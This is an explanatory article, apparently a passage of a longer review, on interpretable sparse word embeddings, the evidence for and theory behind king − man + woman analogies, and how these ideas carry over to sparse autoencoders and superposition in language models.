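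The vectors were nearly as good as word2vec at predicting human similarity ratings, with a correlation of 0.723 compared with 0.732 on the standard 353 word pairs. An extension that uses the surrounding text did slightly better than atoms at sorting the SemEval passages by sense. With five groups, its V-measure was 13.7 and F-score was 47.3.

### Dimensions that are words

With all of these methods, someone still has to look at a dimension's top words and work out what they have in common. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, avoided this step by using the vectors of 3,000 real words as the dictionary, so that each dimension already had a name. The program only has to find the coefficients s, minimizing

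‖v − Σ s_i b_i‖² + α Σ |s_i|

where v is the vector to be rebuilt and the b_i are the fixed word vectors. Templeton also added 11 directions for general and grammatical properties, such as being a noun or a plural, and removed these from each vector before the search. Leaving out those terms, the equation for *carbon* begins:

carbon ≈ 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms + …

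Using real words cost surprisingly little. The reconstruction error was only slightly higher than with a learned dictionary of the same sparsity.

The names raised judges' accuracy at finding intruders from 80% to 84%. But a name is also a clue to the answer. In one example, the judge saw the hint *ant* above the words *beetle*, *insect*, *devote*, *bee* and *ants*.

A dimension's name can also mislead. When Templeton trained a program to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the dimension *shall* counted in a review's favour. This made little sense until Templeton looked at the dimension's top words, which included *henceforth*, *herein* and *hereby*. The dimension seems to represent a formal, old-fashioned tone. Names can also be ambiguous. The equation for *carbon* includes a small amount of *sink*, presumably in the sense of a carbon sink rather than a kitchen sink.

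### How large was the improvement?

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the three experiments that tested both sparse vectors and the originals:

| Experiment | Starting vectors | Original | Faruqui's method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | Four kinds | 57 | 71 | – |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 23 | 28 | 68 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | 26 | 42 | 75 |
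| Templeton | fastText | 31 | 77 | 80 |

Sparse vectors did better than the originals in every experiment. But the scores for Faruqui's method range from 28% to 77%, so numbers from different experiments aren't comparable.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the range. Faruqui's group tested the 25 dimensions that varied most between words, whereas the later experiments chose dimensions at random. This may also be why the original vectors in Faruqui's experiment scored so much higher than anyone else's. Subramanian's group used 1,000 dimensions for Faruqui's method, and Templeton used 3,000. Templeton also left out capitalized words and single letters, both of which can make a list harder to understand. In Templeton's experiment, the confidence intervals for the two sparse methods overlapped, and Templeton's method was clearly ahead only when judges saw the names.

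### What did readability cost?

On other tasks, SPINE improved six of seven scores when it started from GloVe, but when it started from word2vec it improved three and lowered four. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell in both cases, from 66.8 to 64.8 for GloVe and from 68.4 to 62.8 for word2vec.

With 2,000 or more units, the dimensions became easier to read, but the vectors performed much worse on the tasks. Subramanian and colleagues noted that, in the extreme case, every word could have its own dimension. Such dimensions would be perfectly readable, but the vectors would no longer show which words are similar.

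Templeton found a much larger cost on analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen:

| Vectors | Average nonzero entries | Analogies correct | Correct after rebuilding dense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fastText | 300 | 88% | – |
| Less sparse | 127 | 50% | 83% |
| Sparser | 20 | 20% | 33% |

The last column shows accuracy after the sparse vectors were turned back into dense ones. With 127 nonzero entries, this restored most of the accuracy, so the sparse vectors still contained the information, but cosines between them didn't capture it well. With 20 entries, most of the information that analogies need was gone.

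Yet the same 20 entries were enough for simpler tasks. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 86.5% on film reviews and fell only slightly, from 84.2% to 84.0%, on classifying questions. Templeton suggested that analogies suffer more because they require one exact word, so a little noise is enough to make the answer wrong.

### From word vectors to language models

*Word Equations* grew out of Templeton's undergraduate thesis at Williams College, *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding* (2020). Templeton was later a core contributor to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known early studies of sparse autoencoders in language models. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a very small, one-layer language model. Templeton and Bricken developed the training method together, and the paper cites Faruqui's method, Arora's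 atoms, SPINE and Word2Sense as earlier work.

Its autoencoder has the basic SAE design, which minimizes

average ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i )

where f_i is again the strength of feature i. Like SPINE, it has one hidden layer and sets negative values to zero. The main differences are:

| | SPINE | *Towards Monosemanticity* |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 15,000 word vectors | 8 billion activations |
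| Entries in each input | 300 | 512 |
| Learned directions | 1,000 | 4,096 in the main dictionary |
| Range of values | 0 to 1 | 0 upwards, with no cap |
| Sparsity penalty | High averages and in-between values | Sum of all values (L1) |
| Length of each direction | Unrestricted | Always 1 |

The 2023 autoencoder uses an L1 penalty, which Subramanian's group had found less effective. L1 doesn't stop some units from going unused, so Bricken and colleagues periodically reset units that had stopped activating. They fixed the length of the directions, which serves the same purpose as Faruqui's extra penalty. SPINE also pushes each value towards 0 or 1, so a word more or less belongs to a dimension or doesn't, whereas the features in a language model can be active to any degree.

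Bricken and colleagues tried older dictionary learning methods too. They chose the autoencoder partly because it could handle far more data. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might find features in the activations that the language model could not use.

### What the top words leave out

The intrusion test uses only four words from each dimension. In SPINE, a unit could be fully on for 2,250 of the 15,000 words before the average sparsity loss applied, and the test would not cover the other 2,246. Bricken and colleagues warned that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if you look only at the examples that activate them most.

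They therefore took examples from the whole range of each feature's strength. A judge who didn't know which were features and which were neurons scored, out of 14, how well the examples fitted one interpretation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Weak activations were still less clear than strong ones. For one feature that responds to Arabic script, 98% of the tokens were Arabic when it was strongly active, but 25% when it was barely active. Later studies often have a language model do this kind of scoring.

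The test also doesn't check whether a dimension belongs to a particular word. In Word2Sense, the second-largest sense of *bat* has the top words *smuggling*, *smoked*, *cigars* and *smokers*. Judges would easily spot an intruder among these words, but that wouldn't show how the words relate to *bat*. The sense probably comes from British American Tobacco, or BAT, in text converted to lower case.

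Finally, people may be able to understand a dimension that has no effect on what a program does. Templeton acknowledged that intrusion tests give an incomplete picture, and that there was no way to measure interpretability where it would be most useful, in programs built on the vectors. Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can change an activation and let the model continue running. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding a feature at a high value made the model generate text that matched their interpretation of the feature.

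## Does king minus man plus woman really give queen?

If you take the vector for *king*, subtract *man* and add *woman*, the nearest word is usually still *king*. The well-known claim that it is *queen* is misleading, because the standard test doesn't allow *king* as an answer. Word vectors do contain some regularities of the kind the claim suggests. If they are sums of shared parts, the arithmetic would remove a male part from *king* and add a female one, so *queen* would be a sensible result.

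### The test and its exclusion rule

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig introduced the test in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). Each question has the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", for example "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?" The program's answer is

the word x with the highest cos(x, b − a + a*), excluding a, a* and b

The difference a* − a is called the offset. If a relation always corresponds to the same offset, the four words form a parallelogram. The researchers used vectors from an early neural language model with a vocabulary of 82,000 words. Their best vectors answered 39.6% of questions about the forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs correctly, while guessing would get far less than 1% right. This was surprising because the training did not involve analogies. Mikolov's group published another set in 2013, with 19,544 questions about 14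 relations, and it became the standard test.

A small example shows why the exclusion matters. Suppose that word vectors had three entries, which represent how female, how royal and how musical a word's contexts are. *Queen* has a musical part because of the rock band. The arithmetic gives

king − man + woman = (−1, 4, 0) − (−1, 0, 0) + (1, 0, 0) = (1, 4, 0)

| Word | Vector | Cosine with (1, 4, 0) |
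|---|---|---|
| king | (−1, 4, 0) | 0.88 |
| queen | (1, 4, 3) | 0.81 |
| prince | (−2, 3, 2) | 0.59 |
| woman | (1, 0, 0) | 0.24 |
| man | (−1, 0, 0) | −0.24 |

The sum has exactly the right gender, but it lacks the musical part of *queen*, so the nearest word is *king*. Once the rule excludes *king*, *queen* is the nearest word by a wide margin, and the test counts the answer as correct.

If b and the right answer b* have the same length, the sum is closer to b* only when the offset takes it more than halfway from b to b*:

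(a* − a) · (b* − b) > ½ ‖b* − b‖²

For two offsets of equal length, this means the cosine between them must be above 0.5. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) found in *Analogies minus analogy test* that offsets in word2vec are similar in length but far from parallel. The average cosine between offsets ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across four broad types of relation.

Without the exclusion rule, the method usually fails. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that the nearest word was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. Linzen acknowledged that a person solving the puzzle would also rule out the three question words. But if the program needs an explicit rule to do this, a correct answer is weaker evidence that the vectors represent the relation as an offset.

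### How much does the offset contribute?

Levy and Goldberg showed in a second 2014 paper, *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, that for vectors of length 1 the rule amounts to finding the word with the highest

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

A word can therefore score well just by being very similar to b. To see how often this was enough, Linzen ran the test with parts of the question missing. One baseline left out a, and the other simply returned the nearest neighbour of b. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three sets of skip-gram vectors, which differed in how many words on each side counted as context:

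| Context words on each side | Full method | Without a | Nearest neighbour of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 | 24 |
| 10 | 58 | 32 | 25 |

The offset helps, but much of the accuracy doesn't depend on it. The vectors that scored lowest on the full test gained the most from the offset, so ranking vectors by score can be misleading.

Plurals were the most extreme case. The nearest neighbour of a singular noun was its plural 70% of the time. Even when Linzen subtracted the offset instead of adding it, 45% of the answers were right.

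Linzen also reversed the questions. The offset from *Illinois* to *Chicago* is the reverse of the offset from *Chicago* to *Illinois*, so the direction shouldn't matter if offsets are consistent. But accuracy fell from 69% to 17% for US cities and states, perhaps because a state has many cities, whose offsets can't all be the same. Accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals, although each country in the test has one capital. Across the 14 relations, the changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with those for the nearest-neighbour baseline.

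Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a harder test with 98,000 questions about 40 relations. GloVe answered 26.1% correctly, or 6.0% when the program could return the question words. Its accuracy depended heavily on how close the right answer was to b:

| Cosine between b and the right answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 1.3% |
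| 0.3 to 0.4 | 12.1% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 29.7% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 77.3% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5% |

It is reasonable for the test to depend partly on closeness, because *king* and *queen* should be close if they differ only in gender. But two words can also be close without having the relation being tested, and then they pass the test only because they are close.

Closeness doesn't explain every failure. Rogers and colleagues asked which word is to *marry* as *reacquire* is to *acquire*, then repeated the question with nine other verbs that take *re-*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same each time, but only *apply* and *reapply* gave the right answer. The other pairs gave *marries*, *marrying*, *eloped*, *betrothed* or *fiancée*. Even for this simple relation, the offset varies noticeably from verb to verb.

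The vectors contain some of the missing information, but a single offset doesn't recover it. Rogers and colleagues also tested a method that learns from many examples what the possible answers have in common. For *king*, it would learn to recognize words for women and then choose the one closest to *king*. It answered 44.3% of the questions correctly when the question words were excluded and 44.7% when they were allowed, so it didn't need the exclusion rule. It also did much better when the answer was close to b.

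### Are matching pairs more parallel than mismatched ones?

Even parallel offsets don't prove that vectors represent a relation. Countries tend to be in one region of the space and capitals in another, so the offset from *France* to *Beijing* may point in much the same direction as the offset from *China* to *Paris*. That would show that the vectors distinguish countries from capitals, but not that they match each country with its own capital.

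Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the offsets of real pairs with those of shuffled pairs, which match each first word with another pair's second word. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two randomly chosen real offsets are more parallel than two randomly chosen shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every comparison favours the real pairs. These are the results for word2vec:

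| Type of relation | Example | Test accuracy | Average cosine, real pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student, students | 69% | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Word formation | home, homeless | 16% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Facts about the world | Athens, Greece | 20% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Word meaning | sofa, couch | 6% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

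Grammatical relations clearly have their own directions, but for facts about the world, the offsets of shuffled pairs were almost as parallel as those of real ones. Replacing the second words with words from an unrelated category raised the average cosine to 0.26, higher than for the real pairs. A test that only checked whether offsets were parallel would therefore have scored the mismatched pairs above the real ones.

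This test groups masculine and feminine words such as *actor* and *actress* with facts about the world, so we can't tell from the group's low average whether gender is an exception.

The standard test also ranks sets of vectors in the wrong order. The Numberbatch vectors, which are built from a database of facts as well as text, scored only 36% on inflection questions but had the highest pairing consistency of any set, 0.92. Fournier's group concluded that word vectors do encode linguistic regularities, but that researchers should stop using the standard test to measure them.

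An offset is also a simplified model of how people judge relations. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared parallelograms with human judgements of how similar two relations are. The parallelograms matched those judgements better for some relations than for others, and the researchers argued that the geometry of vector spaces imposes a deeper limit. Psychologists had long objected on similar grounds to treating the similarity of single words or objects as distance. Distance is the same in both directions, but people sometimes agree more readily that a is like b than that b is like a.

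### How the exclusion rule distorted findings about bias

Researchers have used analogies to show that word vectors contain social stereotypes. One example, from the title of a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, is that *man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to *homemaker*. In another well-known example, *he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to *nurse*.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the unbiased answer to the second question is presumably *doctor*, which the program could not return. They changed the code to allow it, using the standard word2vec vectors trained on news:

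| Question | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to | gynecologist | doctor |
| *he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to | nurse | doctor |
| *man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to | homemaker | computer programmer |

The answers in the last column don't show that the vectors are unbiased, because the method returns b for almost any question. Allowing the question words as answers reduced accuracy on the standard test from 74% to 21%, usually because the method gave answers such as "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to *king*". Neither version of the test can settle whether *doctor* has a gender bias, because the version that excludes the question words can't return *doctor*, the unbiased answer, and the version that allows them would probably return it even if the vectors were biased.

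Smaller choices, such as the size of the vocabulary, can also change the answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues' second method looked for pairs of words with an offset similar to that of a given pair. Given *man*, *doctor* and *woman*, it returned *midwife*. The researchers had limited the vocabulary to the 50,000 most common words, which excluded *gynecologist*, ranked 51,839th. Without the limit, the method returned *gynecologist*.

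Nissim and colleagues also criticized how researchers chose which answers to report. The first version of a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues reported that *black* is to *criminal* as *caucasian* is to *police*. The researchers had actually asked the reverse question, and the program returned that *caucasian* is to *criminal* as *black* is to *police*. In a later version, one of the reported words ranked 7,172nd on average among the program's answers. Someone looking for a stereotype among thousands of words will probably find one.

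Nissim's group stressed that word vectors do contain human biases, which other methods had shown more convincingly. They objected to using analogies to measure those biases.

### Why would offsets be parallel?

The regularities that remain still need an explanation. Suppose that each word's vector is its full list of PMI values, one for each context word c. The frequency of c cancels when we subtract one list from another:

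PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [ P(c | king) / P(c | queen) ]

The four words therefore form a parallelogram if, for every context word,

P(c | king) / P(c | queen) ≈ P(c | man) / P(c | woman)

If *his* is five times as common near *king* as near *queen*, for example, it should also be about five times as common near *man* as near *woman*. Pennington's group had used the same kind of ratio to compare *ice* with *steam*. Levy and Goldberg's second 2014 paper showed that uncompressed vectors built from word counts can solve analogies, so the regularity comes from the counts rather than from neural training.

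We still need to explain why the ratios should match and why the pattern should survive when training compresses tens of thousands of values into 300. The random-walk model explains why the pattern survives, but only if word vectors are scattered evenly in all directions, which real ones aren't.

In *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017) started instead with paraphrases, such as *king* for a man who is royal. They proved that the vector of the paraphrase is the sum of the vectors of the words it replaces, provided all words are equally common. Analogies follow because *king* is then *man* plus *royal*, and *queen* is *woman* plus *royal*. Real word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common word is about a hundredth as frequent as the most common one. When frequencies differ, simple addition is no longer the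 correct way to combine the vectors.

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, kept the idea of paraphrases but dropped that requirement. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, gives the central equation. For two words a and b that occur together, and any context word c,

PMI({a, b}, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + Δ_c

Δ_c = log [ P(a, b | c) / (P(a | c) · P(b | c)) ] − log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

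The pair has its own PMI with c, which differs from the sum of the two words' PMIs with c by Δ_c, the dependence error. Suppose a and b occur together twice as often as chance predicts. If the same is true in text that contains c, the error is zero. If they occur together four times as often as chance predicts there, the error is log 2, or about 0.7.

To get an analogy, Allen and Hospedales treat {queen, man} as a paraphrase of {king, woman}, meaning that the two pairs occur in similar contexts. Then

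queen + man ≈ king + woman

and moving *man* to the other side gives the famous equation. Besides the dependence error, there is a paraphrase error, which measures how much the contexts of the two pairs differ.

This account needs the fewest assumptions about the text, but its equation for PMI is true of any words, so how much it explains depends on how small the errors are. *King*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* often occur in the same texts, so there is no general reason to expect the dependence errors to be small or to cancel. The paper also leaves open how to find the words that turn one member of a pair into the other, since more than one choice may work.

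Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, linked the distance between two word vectors to how often the words occur together. One of their conditions for an exact analogy is that the four vectors lie in one plane. An exact analogy forms a parallelogram, which always lies in a plane, so this condition assumes part of what needs explaining. The condition also seems unlikely to hold for real words, given how far their offsets are from parallel.

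### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, tried to explain why the ratios match in the first place. In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal and female or not female. Each attribute α is +1 or −1. Words that share an attribute occur together more often, and each attribute has its effect independently of the others. In the simplest version, where each attribute is equally often +1 and −1,

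P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) = (1 + s₁ α_{i,1} α_{j,1}) × (1 + s₂ α_{i,2} α_{j,2}) × …

Here i and j are two words, and s is the strength of an attribute, from 0 to 1. Suppose the strength is 0.6 for royalty and 0.2 for gender. *King* and *queen* share the first attribute but not the second, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as they would by chance. *King* and *woman* share neither, so they occur together 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 times as often as they would by chance.

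The ratios now match exactly. Switching a word from male to female multiplies its co-occurrence with *his* by the same number, whether or not the word is also royal. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

PMI(i, j) = constant + γ₁ α_{i,1} α_{j,1} + γ₂ α_{i,2} α_{j,2} + …, with γ = ½ log [ (1 + s) / (1 − s) ]

Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors whose entries are the attributes, each multiplied by √γ. With royalty first and gender second, and leaving out those multipliers,

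king − man + woman = (1, −1) − (−1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1) = queen

The model also explains why analogies work better with logarithms. Without them, the expanded product for two attributes has an extra term, s₁s₂ times the product of all four α's. This adds a dimension in which a word's value is its royalty times its gender. *Queen* and *man* have the value +1, while *king* and *woman* have −1. *King* minus *man* plus *woman* therefore gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 instead of *queen*'s +1.

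If all the attributes are weak and about equally strong, these extra dimensions matter less than the attributes themselves, so a compressed vector that keeps only the most important dimensions can leave the extra ones out. In real text, however, some attributes are much stronger than others, and the product of two strong ones can matter more than a weak attribute. The model therefore predicts that as vectors get more dimensions, analogies made without logarithms improve and then get worse, while those made with logarithms improve and stay good. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The vectors made with logarithms always did better, and their accuracy levelled off at high dimensions.

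### Why analogies survive without the matching pairs

A program can learn the relation between *king* and *queen* from text in which the two words never share a sentence. In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed the sentences in which matching pairs such as *king* and *queen* or *actor* and *actress* occurred together, and found that the analogies still worked when the words appeared only in separate sentences.

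The attribute model gives a simple reason. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, so the table of PMI values has 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries. Each word has one partner that differs only in gender, so removing the matching pairs changes one entry in each row, or 0.4% of the table. The row for *king* loses its entry for *queen* but keeps those for the other 127 female words and all 128 male words, which are more than enough to establish that *king* is male.

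Korchinski and colleagues made this precise using eigenvalues, which measure how much each dimension contributes to the table. The eigenvalues for attributes grow in proportion to the number of words, while removing the pairs changes them by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of that number. In a large vocabulary, the change is negligible relative to the eigenvalues, and the attribute dimensions stay almost the same as long as their eigenvalues differ.

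The researchers then erased the matching pairs from real Wikipedia counts, and accuracy fell very little. In the model with 12 attributes, they also kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which removed more than 97% of the table, and added random noise to the remaining entries. The vectors still solved analogies very well once they had at least 12 dimensions.

This explanation is the most convincing because it accounts for several observations and doesn't assume that vectors are evenly scattered. However, it depends heavily on the assumption that attributes are independent. If being female affected a royal word's contexts differently from a non-royal word's, the ratios would no longer match. The model also predicts that the arithmetic lands exactly on *queen*, which would make it unnecessary to exclude *king*, but real vectors are much less regular.

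The attribute model may also help explain why results vary so much between relations. Every plural differs from its singular in the same attribute. *Up* and *down* differ in one attribute and *clean* and *dirty* in another, so opposites should have no common offset. Synonyms should barely differ. Opposites and synonyms are among the relations for which Fournier and colleagues found pairing consistency close to chance.

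### Offsets as exchanges of parts

If attributes correspond to directions, sparse coding should be able to find them without a list of analogies. In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) learned a dictionary of 1,000 directions from 300-dimensional word vectors, with an L1 penalty and nonnegative coefficients, much like Murphy's group. They called the directions word factors and named each one after the words with the largest coefficients for it.

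The researchers found one factor with large coefficients for *her*, *queen*, *actress* and *heroine*, and zero for the male words they checked. Other factors represented superlatives, countries and professions. For each of the 14 relations in the standard test, they found a few factors that captured the difference between the paired words. On this view, subtracting *man* and adding *woman* mostly cancels what the two words have in common and swaps the parts that differ.

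Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding single factors to word vectors. The word vectors had an average length of about 7.2 and the factors a length of 1, so they multiplied each factor by 4:

| Starting word | Change | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|
| king | + female | queen |
| good | + superlative | best |
| Italy | + nationality | Italian |
| hospital | + vehicle | ambulance |
| soldier | − military | man |
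| kindle | − book | ipad |

These are selected examples, and the researchers chose the multiplier themselves. But the results suggest that one shared part can replace an offset, without the peculiarities of *man* and *woman*.

The factors also improved scores on the standard test. Zhang's group sorted similar factors into groups and required the answer to score higher on the relevant group than the words on the other side of the relation did. For example, an answer that should be female had to score higher on the female factors than the male words did. This raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.0% for GloVe and from 72.7% to 76.6% for skip-gram. It corrected near misses such as *policemen* instead of *policewoman* and *cheapest* instead of *cheaper*.

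The comparison isn't quite fair, because the new method uses information about which words are on each side of the relation, whereas the old one uses only three words. The more successful method that Rogers and colleagues tested had a similar advantage. Still, the factors could help only if they separated the two kinds of word. Accuracy fell in a few cases, and the researchers thought the grouping had probably left out some of the right factors.

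### What an ambiguous word does to an offset

An offset subtracts whole vectors, including the parts that belong to other meanings. In the example at the start of this section, the rock-band sense of *queen* kept the arithmetic from reaching the word, although the gender was exactly right. Rogers and colleagues mentioned the band as one reason the difference between *king* and *queen* differs from the one between *man* and *woman*.

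Other meanings can also help the analogy by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that *king* had a large "bedding" factor in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, because *king* is a size of bed. *Queen*, also a bed size, was among the top words for that factor. In king − man + woman, the bedding part of *king* stays in the sum and brings it closer to *queen*. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, *king* had no significant bedding factor, and in that text it occurred with the royal factor's top words more than 30 times as often as with the bedding factor's.

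Sense superposition predicts the size of these effects. If 70% of the occurrences of *queen* refer to a monarch and the rest have nothing to do with gender, the female part of its vector should be about 70% as large as that of an unambiguous word. The other 30% adds directions that *man* and *woman* don't have. Both effects make the offset less parallel to the others.

Ambiguity makes some analogy questions impossible to answer correctly. Nissim and colleagues gave the example of *read*, which is spelled the same in the present and past tense. Similarly, *Singapore* is both a country and its capital. A single vector represents both members of each pair, so their offset is zero, and the exclusion rule excludes the right answer.

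Averaging the offsets of many pairs reduces the problem, because the irrelevant parts differ from pair to pair and tend to cancel. Fournier and colleagues derived a formula for the average cosine between the individual offsets and their shared mean direction:

√( 1/N + C · (N − 1)/N )

Here N is the number of pairs, and C is the average cosine between two offsets. With 50 pairs and the 0.30 they found for inflection, the result is about 0.56. Even 50 unrelated offsets would give 0.14, so a positive result isn't by itself evidence of a relation. But the offsets of verbs with *re-* are irregular, so ambiguity is only part of the problem.

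### Offsets in language models

A language model first looks up a fixed vector for each token, before it takes account of the context. These vectors are much like word embeddings, and Fournier and colleagues tested them for two early models, BERT and GPT-2. For inflection, the pairing consistency was 0.82 for BERT and 0.65 for GPT-2, compared with 0.85 for word2vec. For word formation, GPT-2 scored higher than word2vec, at 0.73 to 0.68. Neither BERT nor GPT-2 was far above chance on facts about the world.

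Theory gives some reason to expect similar structure. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) argued that when a program learns only to predict the next word, its vectors come to reflect the main dimensions of a table recording which words can follow which contexts. In a small artificial language about living things, the most important dimension separated animals from plants, and the next separated mammals from other animals. The program also learned the more important dimensions first. The analysis doesn't test analogies, and it assumes that each context's vector can take any value and that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words. Neither assumption is true of a real language model.

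Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found something closer to the original arithmetic inside language models. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, they gave models a few examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense. For several tasks, adding a vector to the activation was an important step in producing the answer. The models did this when they had to recall something from their training, but not when the answer was already in the text. These models add the offset themselves, whereas word2vec never uses one.

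Activations also contain much information that is irrelevant to any particular analogy. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, isolated the relevant part of each activation by using the parts of the language model Llama 2 that copy word meanings. Analogies such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* = *Beijing* worked 80% of the time with that part of the activation, compared with 47% with the whole activation. Using the parts of the model that copy exact tokens worked better for relations of word form, such as *code* and *coding*.

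In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for parallelograms among the features of sparse autoencoders and at first found mostly noise. They then examined activations for pairs of words with known relations and found that irrelevant directions, such as word length, were distorting the parallelograms. Removing those directions made the parallelograms much clearer. The improvement was in the activations for whole words, so it is weaker evidence that the directions in a feature dictionary form parallelograms. If a dictionary separates attributes as Zhang's factors do, *queen* and *woman* would share one *female* feature, and a parallelogram of four features would be unnecessary.

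## What changes when the vectors come from a language model reading a sentence?

In word2vec or GloVe, *tie* has the same vector in both of these sentences:

- He spilled soup all over his new tie.
- After extra time, the match was still a tie.

That vector has a large clothing part and a small match part. In a language model, the activation for *tie* should contain the clothing part in the soup sentence and the match part in the other. It should also contain parts for whatever else is true of that occurrence. The features in this table are invented:

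| Feature | Soup sentence | Match sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The word *tie* | on | on |
| Singular noun | on | on |
| Clothing | on | off |
| Accident | on | off |
| Match result | off | on |

A word embedding summarizes every occurrence of a word, so the vector for *tie* contains both the clothing sense and the match-result sense, even though any one *tie* has only one of them. The features of an activation are all meant to be true of the same occurrence. In the soup sentence, *tie* is a noun, an item of clothing and part of an accident. Sparse coding can split either kind of vector, since both are sums of directions, but a clothing feature in the activation means that this *tie* is clothing, while a clothing part in the embedding means only that people sometimes use the word that way.

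Most language models work from left to right, so the activation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a sentence begins "The tie was", the reader can't yet tell which kind of tie it is, and predicting the next word well requires allowing for both senses. The activation may therefore still contain both as alternatives, much as an embedding does.

### Two kinds of superposition

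Researchers who study language models usually use "superposition" to mean feature superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, rather than sense superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used the word this way in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The active features in an activation also add up, but Elhage's group treated that as a separate property, which they called linearity. A network with ten features in ten dimensions could add them up without any superposition.

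In a space with n dimensions, only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more than n features if it tolerates some interference, meaning that activating one feature looks like slightly activating others. This works best when features are sparse, so that few are active at once.

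Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with very small networks that had to compress a list of feature values and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

In one example, x contains five feature values, W turns them into two numbers, and Wᵀ turns those back into five. The constants b and the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, help filter out interference. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them like the corners of a pentagon.

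A regular pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. Suppose b is zero and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. The network recovers 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and zero for the rest. A slightly negative b would remove the false 0.31s. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, the network recovers only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is inactive but lies between them.

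Sense superposition and feature superposition have different causes. Feature superposition comes from having too few dimensions. With enough dimensions, every feature could have its own direction at right angles to the rest. More dimensions would not remove sense superposition, because a single vector for *tie* would still have to cover all its meanings. A word embedding can have both. Arora's dictionary had 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions, so if the atoms are real features, the embedding also has feature superposition.

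Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that the directions a network uses for different items can overlap much more if it only ever has to represent one item at a time. Word senses in a language model are close to this case, because an occurrence of *tie* rarely has two meanings at once. A model could therefore use overlapping directions for them with little interference. In a word embedding, the vector for *tie* always contains both senses, so overlapping directions would be harder to tell apart.

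### Which parts of the older theory carry over?

The theory of sense superposition applies most directly to a language model's input embeddings, because each token has one fixed vector for all its senses. But the proof by Arora and colleagues depends on a linear map from a word's average context to its vector, and they tested that map only on word embeddings. A language model learns its input vectors together with many layers that process context, so the weight of each sense in a vector need not match that sense's share of the word's occurrences.

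The average activation for *tie* equals the sum of the average activations for its senses, each weighted by its share of the occurrences. This follows from the definition of an average, so this step of the argument needs no theorem for activations. But these weights don't apply to a single activation. When *tie* means a match result, that sense can be present at full strength, even if it is rare in the text as a whole.

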